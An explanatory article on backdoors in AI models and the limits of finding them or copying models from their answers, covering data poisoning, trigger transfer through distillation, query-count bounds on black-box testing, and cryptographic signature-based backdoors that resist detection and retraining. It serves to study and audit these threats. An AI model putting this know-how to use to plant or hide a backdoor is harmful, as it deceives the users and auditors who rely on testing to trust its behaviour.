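# Hidden triggers in AI models and the limits of copying a model from its answers

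## What a hidden trigger is, and what it means to copy a model from its answers

An AI model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and returns an output, such as a label or a paragraph of text. A long list of numbers, the model's weights, determines the output for each input. Large models have billions of weights, and people learn very little from reading them, so they judge a model mostly by trying it out.

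A hidden trigger is a rare input, or a rare feature of an input, that switches on behaviour the model shows nowhere else. Testing the model will usually miss it. If someone planted the trigger deliberately, the trigger and the behaviour together are called a *backdoor*.

Triggers also matter to anyone who copies a model by collecting its answers. Companies do this with their own models to get cheaper ones, and an outsider can try it on a model available only over the internet. If the questions never include the trigger, the answers contain no example of the hidden behaviour, so it is unclear whether the copy will have it.

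### The two-case rule

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of language models, write the idea down as a rule with two cases. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output and $T$ the trigger:

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_t(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p_b(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the model returns $y$ when it receives $x$. The distribution $p_b$ is the model's baseline behaviour, and $p_t$ is the target behaviour that the trigger switches on. On inputs without the trigger, called *clean inputs*, a backdoored model and one without a backdoor can have exactly the same output probabilities.

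A bank might use a model to decide on loans. Each application gives the applicant's age, income and address and the amount requested, and has a box for an eight-digit reference number. On almost every application the model follows a sensible rule that approves 60% of applicants and rejects 40%. But if the box contains one particular number, the secret code, the model approves the loan whoever is applying. Here $T$ is the code, $p_b$ is the sensible rule, and $p_t$ puts all its probability on "approve". This is a simplified variant of an example by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), where a bank buys its classifier from a dishonest supplier. They point out that the bank can easily check accuracy on a sample of typical applications, but that such checks will miss odd behaviour on inputs that are rare in the sample.

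Two rates measure how closely a real backdoor follows the rule. The *trigger success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour, and the *false trigger rate* is the share of clean inputs that do. For the loan classifier these are 100% and zero. Real backdoors are less consistent. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), a study of backdoors under copying, includes a language model with a false trigger rate of 13%, so anyone sampling that model's answers would soon see bad ones. A trigger must also be rare in normal use, or users will grow suspicious, according to the glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues wrote for the US standards institute NIST.

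The boundary between the two cases can also be unclear, because Bullwinkel's group found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model they tried, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. The loan classifier's trigger, however, works only if all eight digits match.

### How triggers get in

The stop-sign experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the usual historical reference. *BadNets* describes a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network, receives the weights, and accepts them if the network does well on test data the customer kept back. A dishonest trainer can add falsified examples to the training data (*poisoning*), change the training settings, or write some of the weights directly. Vassilev and colleagues also list tampering with the source code of the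 training software. With language models, the culprit need not be the trainer. Developers gather training text from the public web, where anyone can put poisoned documents, so an honest developer may train on them by accident.

Gu and colleagues worked with a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They poisoned its training data with mislabeled pictures of signs that had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on them. They trained a separate version for each of three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The backdoored detectors classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with stickers as speed limits. On clean images, a detector trained without poisoned data averaged 90.0% accuracy, against 89.3% for the yellow-square version, 90.2% for the flower and 87.1% for the bomb. A careful buyer might have suspected the bomb version because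 its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% for the unpoisoned detector, but the other two would pass any reasonable accuracy test.

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that a trigger added to training images by software could also work as a physical object on the street. The backdoor survived retraining in a weakened form. After the network was adapted to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the sticker.

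### What an outsider gets to see

A *query* is one input sent to a model, together with the output received. A person with *black-box access* can make queries and see nothing else. With the loan classifier, they see only "approve" or "reject" for each input. *White-box access* means having the model's full description, including its weights. Anyone who downloads a model that its maker has published has this access.

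Researchers call the range between the two grey-box access, and the important part of it for copying is access to the *logits*, the numerical scores a model gives to every possible output before one is chosen. Suppose the loan classifier scores an application 1.2 for "approve" and 0.2 for "reject". The standard conversion raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives approval a probability of 73%. The black-box user learns only that the application was approved, while the user with logits also learns that the decision was fairly close. The difference in what they learn is far larger with a language model, which scores every token in its vocabulary at each step, often more than 32,000 of them, while the black-box user sees only the token that came out.

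The three levels come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adapted them to AI, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place logits at the middle level. Older work uses "black-box" more loosely. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, apply the term even to a service that returns a precise confidence value with each answer, so a "black-box" result from those years may rely on more than the answers alone.

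Outsiders, including professional evaluators, usually have only black-box access to a model. According to *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), the most powerful models run on their owners' computers and others can only query them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

### Three standards for a copy

*Model extraction* means building a copy $\hat{O}$ of an original model $O$ from its answers to queries. Whether the copy is good depends on what the copier wanted. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals.

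*Task accuracy* is how often the copy is right, $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[\hat{O}(x)=y]$, where $y$ is now the correct answer and $D$ is the distribution of real cases. The original does not appear in the formula, so a copy can be more accurate than the original. *Fidelity* is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, $\Pr_{x\sim D}[\hat{O}(x)=O(x)]$. A faithful copy has to repeat the original's mistakes, so the two goals conflict whenever the original makes any. *Functional equivalence* means that $\hat{O}(x)=O(x)$ for every possible input $x$.

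Someone who copies a model from its answers alone can at best achieve functional equivalence, meaning that the copy gives the same output as the original for every input. They can't determine the original's exact weights, because many different sets of weights produce identical outputs. In a common type of neural network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged.

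Suppose someone copies the loan classifier as well as anyone could from ordinary applications. The copy reproduces the sensible rule perfectly and lacks only the response to the code. Suppose also that the sensible rule makes the right decision on 97% of 10,000 past applications, none of which contains the code.

| Measure | Inputs | Result for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | The 10,000 past applications | 97%, the same as the original |
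| Fidelity | The 10,000 past applications | 100% |
| Fidelity | Applications with random reference numbers | 99.9999996% |
| Fidelity | Applications that carry the code | 60% |
| Functional equivalence | Every possible application | Fails |

If reference numbers are random, one application in 100 million carries the code by chance. The sensible rule would have approved 60% of those anyway, so the original and the copy disagree on four applications in a billion. But people who know the code include it deliberately. On applications that all carry the code, the original approves everyone and the copy approves its usual 60%, so they disagree on 40%. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we know the distribution of applications used to measure it.

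Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on ordinary test data and on inputs spread evenly over the whole input space. They found that 10,000 random inputs were enough for stable estimates on the models they studied. On the loan classifier, a sample of that size would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the code.

Functional equivalence is achievable for some models. The same researchers used German credit data to train a decision tree, which is a flowchart of simple tests, and theirs had 26 end points. They put it behind BigML's query service and then, from another account, recovered an exact description of every path through the tree with 1,150 queries in 631 seconds. The replies made this easier because each included a confidence score that nearly always identified the end point, along with a list of the fields the tree had consulted. If the loan classifier had been a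 tree behind that interface, a copier who left the reference box blank could still have seen the box listed and known where to look, which a bare "approve" or "reject" would not have revealed.

### Distillation

The usual way to copy a large model is *distillation*, in which a *student* model is trained to imitate the outputs of a *teacher*. Developers do this openly. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning text was used to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. An outsider can use the same method for model extraction, as far as their access allows.

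In *logit distillation* the student matches the teacher's scores for all possible next tokens. If the teacher gives token $k$ at position $j$ the probability $q_{jk}$ and the student gives it $p_{jk}$, training pushes down

$$-\sum_j\sum_k q_{jk}\log p_{jk},$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. This requires the teacher's scores, and so more than black-box access.

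In *sequence distillation*, the student trains only on text that the teacher produced. Training minimizes $-\log p(\hat{y}\mid x)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the teacher's text, so the student becomes more likely to produce that text when given the input $x$. Kim and Rush introduced this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in that field, also uses the terms "soft distillation" for matching the teacher's probabilities and "hard distillation" for training on its text.

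Sequence distillation discards much of the teacher's distribution over outputs. Kim and Rush estimated that, for German and English, a single translation the teacher picked accounted on average for only 1.3% of the probability the teacher spread over all translations. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality, so text alone can evidently be enough to copy the ordinary task. This doesn't guarantee that the student will also copy a trigger, because when every training input is clean, the student is trained only on answers the teacher gave while following $p_b$.

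### Finding the trigger and copying it

Whether an outsider can find the trigger and whether a copy of the model contains it are separate questions, and their answers are easy to confuse.

Someone who downloads the loan classifier's weights also gets the hidden code, perhaps without knowing it. Even if an insider then tells them the code, a separate copy trained on ordinary applications will still lack it. But distillation can transfer a backdoor even when the training material contains no examples of it. Mansurov and colleagues used such material to train students from teachers with a planted trigger that made them refuse requests. Students trained only on text picked up almost none of the backdoor, but among those trained to match the teachers' logits, the most affected refused 85.5% of triggered requests. The trigger consisted of common words, which may have made it easier to transfer.

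The purpose of the copy determines whether a missing trigger is a benefit or a problem. A bank that wants only the sensible rule is better off without the code. But an auditor who examines the copy because they can't access the original won't find the trigger there, and a clean copy is no evidence that the original is clean.

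## Proofs by counting: how many questions it takes to find or copy a trigger

How hard it is to find a trigger with only black-box access depends largely on how many inputs the tester might have to try. If one input in a billion sets off the hidden behaviour and the answers to all the others give no hint of it, the tester must find that input by luck or by working through the possibilities. The same limit applies to copying the model exactly from its answers, because an exact copy must also match the model on that input.

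### Testing at random

Suppose the trigger covers a share $q$ of the inputs from which a tester draws at random. One test misses it with probability $1-q$, so $N$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^N\approx e^{-qN}.$$

If $q$ is one in a billion and the tester runs a million tests, the tester has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing unusual. The tester would need about 700 million tests for an even chance of hitting the trigger, and about 3 billion for a 95% chance.

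The same formula gives an upper limit on $q$ after $N$ tests without a hit. A tester can take the limit to be the value of $q$ at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $(1-q)^N=0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $q\approx -\ln(0.05)/N$, which is $2.996/N$. So after $N$ clean tests, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that $q$ is below about $3/N$. Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular adverse event. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a lower one.

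*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the calculation to safety tests of AI systems. If a trigger covers one input in a thousand, the first hit takes 1,000 tests on average. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires 2,996 tests, and a 99% chance requires 4,606. Real test sets are often smaller. They typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A thousand clean tests are compatible with a $q$ of 0.3%, which would mean three million triggered answers per billion queries.

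Testers can sometimes do better than the $3/N$ rule by measuring small risks on individual questions. A question that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one once in a thousand tries, so Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test question. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to forecast the risk over many more questions. Using 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. But the method works only if the probabilities rise as questions get closer to the rare bad case. If a backdoor follows the two-case rule exactly, the model keeps its baseline probabilities on all clean inputs, so a curve fitted to those inputs contains no information about the trigger.

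The $3/N$ rule bounds $q$, the trigger's share of inputs, only for the test inputs. Its share in use may be far higher, even without an attacker. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

Srivastava also proves a bound on how badly a tester can be misled. Take two models, one safe and one with a trigger that covers a share $q$ of test inputs and a share $r$ of inputs in use. Let $L$ be the extra harm per triggered input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then any method of estimating harm in use from $N$ random tests has, on at least one of the two models, an average error of at least

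$$\frac{rL}{4}(1-q)^N.$$

Suppose that criminals who know the loan classifier's code submit 10% of all applications and that each of their loans is a total loss, so $r=0.1$ and $L=1$. Suppose also that the bank has tested a million applications with random reference numbers. Its estimate of the loss rate must be off by at least 2.5 percentage points for one of the two models. The tests almost certainly gave the same results for both models, so the bank has to give both the same estimate, although their true loss rates differ by ten percentage points.

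### Choosing the questions

A tester can choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. With the loan classifier, a sensible tester would take an application that the ordinary rule rejects and keep resubmitting it, changing only the reference number and never repeating one. An approval would then reveal the code.

Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) proves that a learner, however carefully it chooses its queries, may need $2^n-1$ of them to identify one marked string among the $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary digits. In each query, called a *membership query*, the learner submits a string and hears whether it is the marked one. The proof imagines an opponent who answers without having settled on a marked string and keeps a list of all the strings that could still be the marked one. As long as at least two strings are on the list, the opponent answers no to each query and crosses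 off the submitted string. Every string still on the list is consistent with all the answers so far, so a learner who stops early and names one of them may be wrong. Each query removes at most one string, so it takes at least $2^n-1$ queries to reduce the list to one.

The argument holds even though the opponent doesn't commit to a string in advance. If the learner follows a fixed method and the last remaining string had been marked from the start, the learner would have asked the same questions and heard the same answers. So for every fixed method, some string chosen in advance takes this long to find.

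The loan classifier's code has eight decimal digits, so finding it takes at most 99,999,999 queries. If the supplier picked the code at random, a tester who never repeats a number will find it after about 50 million queries on average. Testing random numbers with repeats takes 100 million on average, twice as many. An auditor who doesn't know whether a code exists needs one more query in the worst case, because after 99,999,999 rejections the last number could be the code, or there could be none.

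A good question usually rules out many possibilities at once. In twenty questions, each good question removes half of them, so twenty can separate about a million. But a membership query tests a single string, so a "no" rules out only that string. Srivastava proves a version of this for triggers placed at random. If each input has a chance $q$ of belonging to the trigger, then $m$ queries hit it with probability at most $mq$, no matter how the tester uses earlier answers to choose later queries.

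### The question a model can't answer

Angluin also studied a more powerful kind of question, the *equivalence query*, in which the learner proposes a complete description of the set of marked strings. The reply is either "yes" or a *counterexample*, a string that the description gets wrong.

How much this helps depends on what the learner may propose. In the 1988 paper, every proposal must have the form "the marked string is $x$". The opponent can reply that $x$ itself is a counterexample, which removes only one string from the list, so the learner again needs $2^n-1$ queries. But Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, points out that one query is enough if the learner may also propose that no string is marked, because the only possible counterexample is the marked string.

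With an equivalence query, an auditor could propose that the loan classifier has no secret code and receive either a confirmation or a counterexample, which would be an application containing the code. Black-box access doesn't allow this, because the model returns one output for one input, and answering an equivalence query requires knowing how the model behaves on every input. The auditor can check the proposal against the model's answers one at a time, but those checks are membership queries. In practice, a counterexample is more likely to come from an accident or an investigation, such as when a bank looks into a bad loan and notices that the model should have rejected it.

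The gap between the two kinds of question appears in finite automata as well as secret codes. These are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. Angluin had earlier shown that a learner who can use both kinds of query can identify any such machine in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Membership queries alone can't achieve this, Angluin explains, because a small automaton can accept a single secret string, like a password, and reject everything else. The 1990 paper proves that equivalence queries alone aren't enough either.

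### A small network with a large secret

These results concern abstract sets of strings, but Jagielski and colleagues proved that even very small neural networks can hide a password. Some two-layer networks of width $3k$, where each input feature can take $p$ values, require on the order of $p^k$ queries to copy exactly, even for someone who sees the logits.

The construction uses the most common building block of neural networks, the function $R(z)=\max(0,z)$, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a pixel $x$ with whole-number values from 0 to 255, and let its secret value be $v$. Three of these blocks make a bump:

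$$B_v(x)=R(x-v+1)-2R(x-v)+R(x-v-1).$$

If $v$ is 137, the bump equals 1 when the pixel is 137 and zero at every other whole number. At 139, for example, the three terms are 3, −4 and 1. The network computes one bump for each of $k$ pixels, adds them up, subtracts $k-1$, and applies $R$ again. If all $k$ pixels have their secret values, the sum is $k$ and the output is 1. If even one is wrong, the sum is at most $k-1$ and the output is zero. (The scaling factor printed in the paper's proof would make each bump peak at one half, and then the output would be zero everywhere for $k$ of 2 or more. The argument works once the bumps peak at 1.)

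The counting is then the same as Angluin's. There are $p^k$ possible combinations, each with its own network, and a query that returns zero rules out one of them. Logits don't help, because the score is exactly zero on every wrong combination, even those close to the right one.

| | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the network | 12 | 24 |
| Possible combinations, $256^k$ | 4.3 billion | $1.8\times10^{19}$ |
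| Time to try them all at a million queries a second | 72 minutes | About 585,000 years |

Doubling the width of the network squares the number of queries. The larger network still has only 24 bump-making units, while real image classifiers have many thousands of units and far more than eight pixels. A copier who sends the larger network a million random images will almost certainly get back only zeros and build a copy that always returns zero. On random images, that copy is wrong about one time in $1.8\times10^{19}$.

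This is a worst-case result about a family of networks designed to be hard to copy. It doesn't imply that networks trained on ordinary tasks need close to $p^k$ queries, and the same researchers recovered the weights of some trained two-layer networks from the networks' answers. But they conclude that any efficient method of exact copying must assume that the target isn't one of the hard cases, and a copier who can't see inside the original can't check that assumption.

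### Comparing two networks with the weights in hand

Suppose the copier finishes and the owner, who has the full weights of both networks, wants to know whether they agree on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-hard*. This means that if the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the networks.

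Their proof encodes a puzzle called subset sum in a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. For example, the list might be 5, 11, 18, 27, 40 and the target 50. The network has one on-off input for each number, and its first layer adds up the numbers whose inputs are on. The network then applies the bump from the last construction, centred on 50, to this sum. It outputs 1 if the sum is 50 and zero otherwise. The second network in the comparison always returns zero.

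The two networks agree on every input unless the puzzle has a solution, and any input on which they differ is a solution. Here the solution is the input that switches on 5, 18 and 27, and it is in effect a trigger. Anyone can inspect the whole network, including the list and the target, but finding the trigger still means solving the puzzle. There are only 32 combinations to check with five numbers, but about $10^{30}$ with 100.

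Under the usual conjecture, the theorem rules out a fast general procedure for certifying whether any two networks behave identically, but inspecting weights can still be useful. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and many subset-sum puzzles are easy. If all the numbers are small, a computer can solve even a long list quickly by recording which totals are reachable. An inspector might also find the bump suspicious without knowing which input activates it.

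### Why learning theory counts the copy as a success

These results concern exact copies, but copiers usually accept approximate ones. The standard theory of learning from examples formalizes this goal as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

In Angluin's version, a learner receives labelled examples drawn at random from some distribution $D$. The error of the learner's answer is the probability that it disagrees with the truth on a fresh example from the same $D$. The learner succeeds if

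$$\Pr[\text{error}<\varepsilon]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how much error is acceptable and $\delta$ how often the learner may fail to meet that standard through an unlucky sample. For a copier, the error is one minus the fidelity on $D$.

Angluin shows how to replace an equivalence query with random examples under this standard. The learner makes a proposal, draws some examples, and accepts the proposal if none of them contradicts it. By the random-testing formula, a proposal with an error of $\varepsilon$ or more passes $N$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 95% confidence, 2,996 examples are enough. Someone who proposes that the loan classifier has no secret code, and finds no contradiction in 2,996 random applications, has met the PAC standard even though the classifier does have a secret code.

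In Angluin's treatment of the marked string, exact identification takes $2^n-1$ equivalence queries in the worst case, but the number of examples needed for PAC learning grows only in proportion to $n$. If the marked string appears among the examples, the learner names it. Otherwise, the learner names any string that hasn't appeared among the unmarked examples. This string is usually wrong, but the learner still succeeds because, with high probability, both it and the marked string are too rare under $D$ for the mistake to matter.

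The copy of the loan classifier without the code disagrees with the original on four ordinary applications in a billion, so it would fail the PAC standard only if $\varepsilon$ were set below that figure. By the same formula, checking a copy with so small an $\varepsilon$ takes about 750 million applications. The PAC standard usually takes far fewer only because it allows differences as rare as the trigger.

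The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from $D$, so it does not apply when someone picks inputs on purpose. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar point about ordinary software, using the example of a "hopeful adder", a function that usually returns the sum of its two inputs. If many hours of testing by normal users turn up no failure, the adder will probably almost never fail in normal use. But that testing does not protect against a hacker who deliberately looks for the strange inputs that make it fail.

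Even an approximate copy can take a very large number of examples. Jagielski and colleagues cite a result by Das and others on deep networks with random weights. Learning methods that use only noisy averages over the data, including the usual training method, gradient descent, need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the depth of such a network. Because this difficulty doesn't come from a rare trigger, the copy can be poor on ordinary inputs too.

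### A secret that any working code gives away

So far the outsider has had to guess, and with the subset-sum network the owner of the code is no better off. For some functions, though, having any working code is far more useful than being able to ask questions. In 2001 Barak and six colleagues constructed such a function in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. They were studying *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can learn anything useful from its code.

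A simplified version of their program, $P$, contains three secret strings $a$, $b$ and $c$, each made of $n$ random binary digits. It has two modes:

$$P(0,x)=\begin{cases}b & \text{if } x=a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad P(1,Q)=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } Q(0,a)=b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In mode 0, the program $P$ checks a password and returns $b$ if the password is $a$. In mode 1, the input $Q$ is the code of another program. $P$ runs $Q$ on $a$ for a limited number of steps and returns $c$ if $Q$ outputs $b$.

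Someone who can only send queries will see zeros unless they guess $a$ in mode 0 or, in mode 1, supply a program that returns $b$ when given $a$. They know neither string, so either attempt is a blind guess among $2^n$ possibilities, which is more than $10^{38}$ when $n=128$.

Someone who has the code of $P$ needs only one step, which is to run $P$ in mode 1 with its own code as the input. $P$ then checks whether $P(0,a)=b$, which is true by design, and returns $c$. They don't have to read or understand the code, and scrambling it, however thoroughly, makes no difference because the check depends only on what the code does.

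The construction also rules out making an exact copy of $P$ from a feasible number of queries, except by an extremely lucky guess. Anyone with an exact copy could submit its code in mode 1 and receive $c$, but a feasible number of queries isn't enough to learn $c$ without such a guess. Yet a program that always returns zero agrees with $P$ on practically every input that a person without the secrets would think to try.

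Barak's essay explains that, because of the counterexample, no obfuscator can meet one natural definition of obfuscation. That definition requires an obfuscator to protect every program that is hard to learn from its inputs and outputs, so that nobody can reconstruct the source from the scrambled version. Weaker definitions remain possible, and some programs may well be easy to protect.

The result is encouraging for auditors because it proves that access to a model's code or weights can reveal more than any number of queries they could feasibly make. But $P$ reveals its secret because it has a mode that tests other programs, and the loan classifier has no such mode. The proof doesn't show that the classifier's weights will reveal its trigger code.

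### What the counting takes for granted

The huge query counts depend on triggers being exact and unguessable. An exact trigger works only when it is complete, and a near miss produces the same answer as any clean input. If the loan classifier's approval score rose slightly with each correct digit, a tester who could see the scores could work out the eight-digit code one digit at a time, in at most 80 queries (ten per digit) instead of 100 million.

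If a trigger is unguessable, the tester has no reason to try one candidate before another. But people don't always choose codes at random. If the supplier used a date from the last hundred years, the tester has only about 36,500 codes to try.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that trained language models often respond to part of a trigger, which can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to find one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $3\times10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers, far too many to search. But suppose one of the five tokens sets off the behaviour half the time on its own. A tester who recognises the behaviour can then try every token in the vocabulary five times, which takes 160,000 queries and has about a 97% chance of exposing it.

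## Proofs from cryptography: triggers that no efficient test can find

Anyone who tries enough codes can find the eight-digit code that triggers the loan classifier's backdoor, and someone with the weights may be able to read it from them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest supplier can use cryptography to hide a backdoor far better. One of their backdoors can be added to any classifier, and no feasible number of queries will expose it. Two others work only in simple kinds of network, but they stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights.

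These proofs assume that a tester has limited computing time as well as a limited number of queries. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible key. But any fast way to detect the trigger would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve fast, such as forging a digital signature.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an honest supplier trains classifiers with some method, *Train*. A dishonest supplier uses a pair of algorithms instead. *Backdoor* trains a classifier $\tilde h$ and produces a secret key along with it. *Activate* takes an input $x$ and the key and returns a slightly altered input that gets the opposite answer. If the two possible answers are 1 and −1, this means

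$$\tilde h(\text{Activate}(x;\text{key}))=-\tilde h(x).$$

In the loan classifier, the key is the eight-digit code, and Activate takes a rejected application and writes the code in the reference box.

Now take a test $A$ that examines one model and returns 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

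is negligible, where $h$ comes from Train and $\tilde h$ from Backdoor. A perfect test would score 1, and a test that always raises the alarm scores 0.

"Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined relative to a security parameter $n$, which works like the length of a key. An efficient test takes time that grows only polynomially with $n$, and a negligible difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$. The supplier can make detection harder by choosing a larger $n$. But the guarantee only describes how the difficulty grows with $n$, so we can't use it to calculate how many years it would take to detect a backdoor for a particular $n$.

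A backdoor has *black-box undetectability* if no efficient test can detect it by querying the model, and *white-box undetectability* if no efficient test can detect it even with access to the complete model, including its weights. Both definitions cover tests that nobody has invented yet. Most research on backdoors has no such guarantee. Someone publishes a detector, someone else designs a backdoor that evades it, and the cycle repeats.

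Goldwasser and colleagues also define *non-replicability*, which means that seeing the backdoor in use gives someone almost no help in triggering it themselves. The loan code lacks this property, because anyone who sees one triggered application learns the code. The formal definition compares two attackers who both have the model, one of whom can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples improve the attacker's chance of making a new triggered input by at most a negligible amount. The definition has to be comparative because *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small, well-chosen changes, can fool many classifiers that have no backdoor.

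### A checksum and its faults

The paper starts with a simple version, in which the supplier divides an input's numbers into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each group. A small added circuit checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is even or odd. If all $n$ results match the secret bits, the network returns whatever answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it returns its usual answer.

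A given input matches randomly chosen bits with probability $2^{-n}$. For $n=2048$, a value the paper suggests, that is about one in $10^{616}$, so trying to find a match by querying the model is hopeless. But someone who knows the bits can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group, and can choose the model's answer by changing one more number.

But anyone with the weights can see the checksum and read the secret bits. The backdoor is also replicable, because someone who knows how the groups are divided can work out every secret bit from a single triggered input.

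### Signatures instead of a checksum

A *digital signature* is a string that proves who approved a message. The signer computes it from the message using a secret signing key, and anyone can check it using a public verification key. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their own choosing. Secure signature schemes exist if *one-way functions* exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography already depends on that assumption.

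Goldwasser and colleagues divide the input into a main part $w$, a bit $y$ for the desired answer, and a space $\sigma$ for a signature. The backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the answer that } y \text{ asks for} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the loan form's reference box is long enough to hold a signature. The supplier puts the verification key in the classifier and keeps the signing key. When a customer pays for a guaranteed loan, the supplier signs the other details on the form, and the customer writes the signature in the box. A friend who copies that signature onto their own form gains nothing, because it doesn't match the friend's name and income.

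The proof of black-box undetectability relies on the clean and backdoored models giving the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature. To find an input on which the models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is assumed to be infeasible.

This argument still works if the tester has the weights of both models. The weights of $\tilde h$ contain the verification key, but signature schemes are secure even when everyone knows that key. So nobody without the signing key can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. This is a stronger obstacle than the subset-sum puzzle, which is hard only in the worst case, because forging a signature is hard for practically every key the supplier might draw at random.

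The proof of non-replicability has two cases for a new application that an attacker makes after seeing many triggered ones. If the new application contains a new valid signature, the attacker has forged it. If it fools the classifier without one, it is an ordinary adversarial example, which the attacker could have found without the supplier's help by generating their own pair of keys, putting their own verification key into the classifier, and signing all the example applications themselves.

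### Noticing a backdoor without finding its trigger

The signature version adds a checking circuit to the model, which someone with the weights might notice. The proof doesn't address this weakness. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, say that white-box inspection would easily find the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it in their main construction. They also show how to write the check as a four-layer network, which they think looks more natural, but they couldn't prove that it is undetectable.

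An auditor with the weights could therefore discover the loan classifier's backdoor and remove its circuit, but still be unable to write an application that triggers it. Eggen and colleagues describe a similar case in language models. Draguns and others built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the standard design for such models, so that even someone with the weights can't efficiently trigger the hidden behaviour without the key. That construction isn't fully white-box undetectable either.

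Training the model further on the bank's own data usually wouldn't destroy the backdoor. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the error. On clean inputs the checking circuit always outputs "no signature", and a slight change to one of its weights usually doesn't alter that output. The gradient is then zero and the circuit stays intact. Only a signed input could change this, and the bank can't make one.

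Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general result for networks built from units that output only 0 or 1. Any such network can be replaced by three copies of itself and a majority vote. Changing one weight can alter at most one of the three votes, so the output never changes, every gradient is zero, and gradient descent has no effect. The bank would presumably notice that its training was changing nothing, but a supplier can avoid this by protecting only the checking circuit, so that the rest of the model still learns.

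Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, connected a signature checker to modern image classifiers. They note that retraining doesn't weaken the checker because it is separate from the classifier's parameters. This separation also means that someone who can edit the whole system can probably remove the checker without harming the classifier.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

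To hide a backdoor from someone with the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to *random Fourier features*, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

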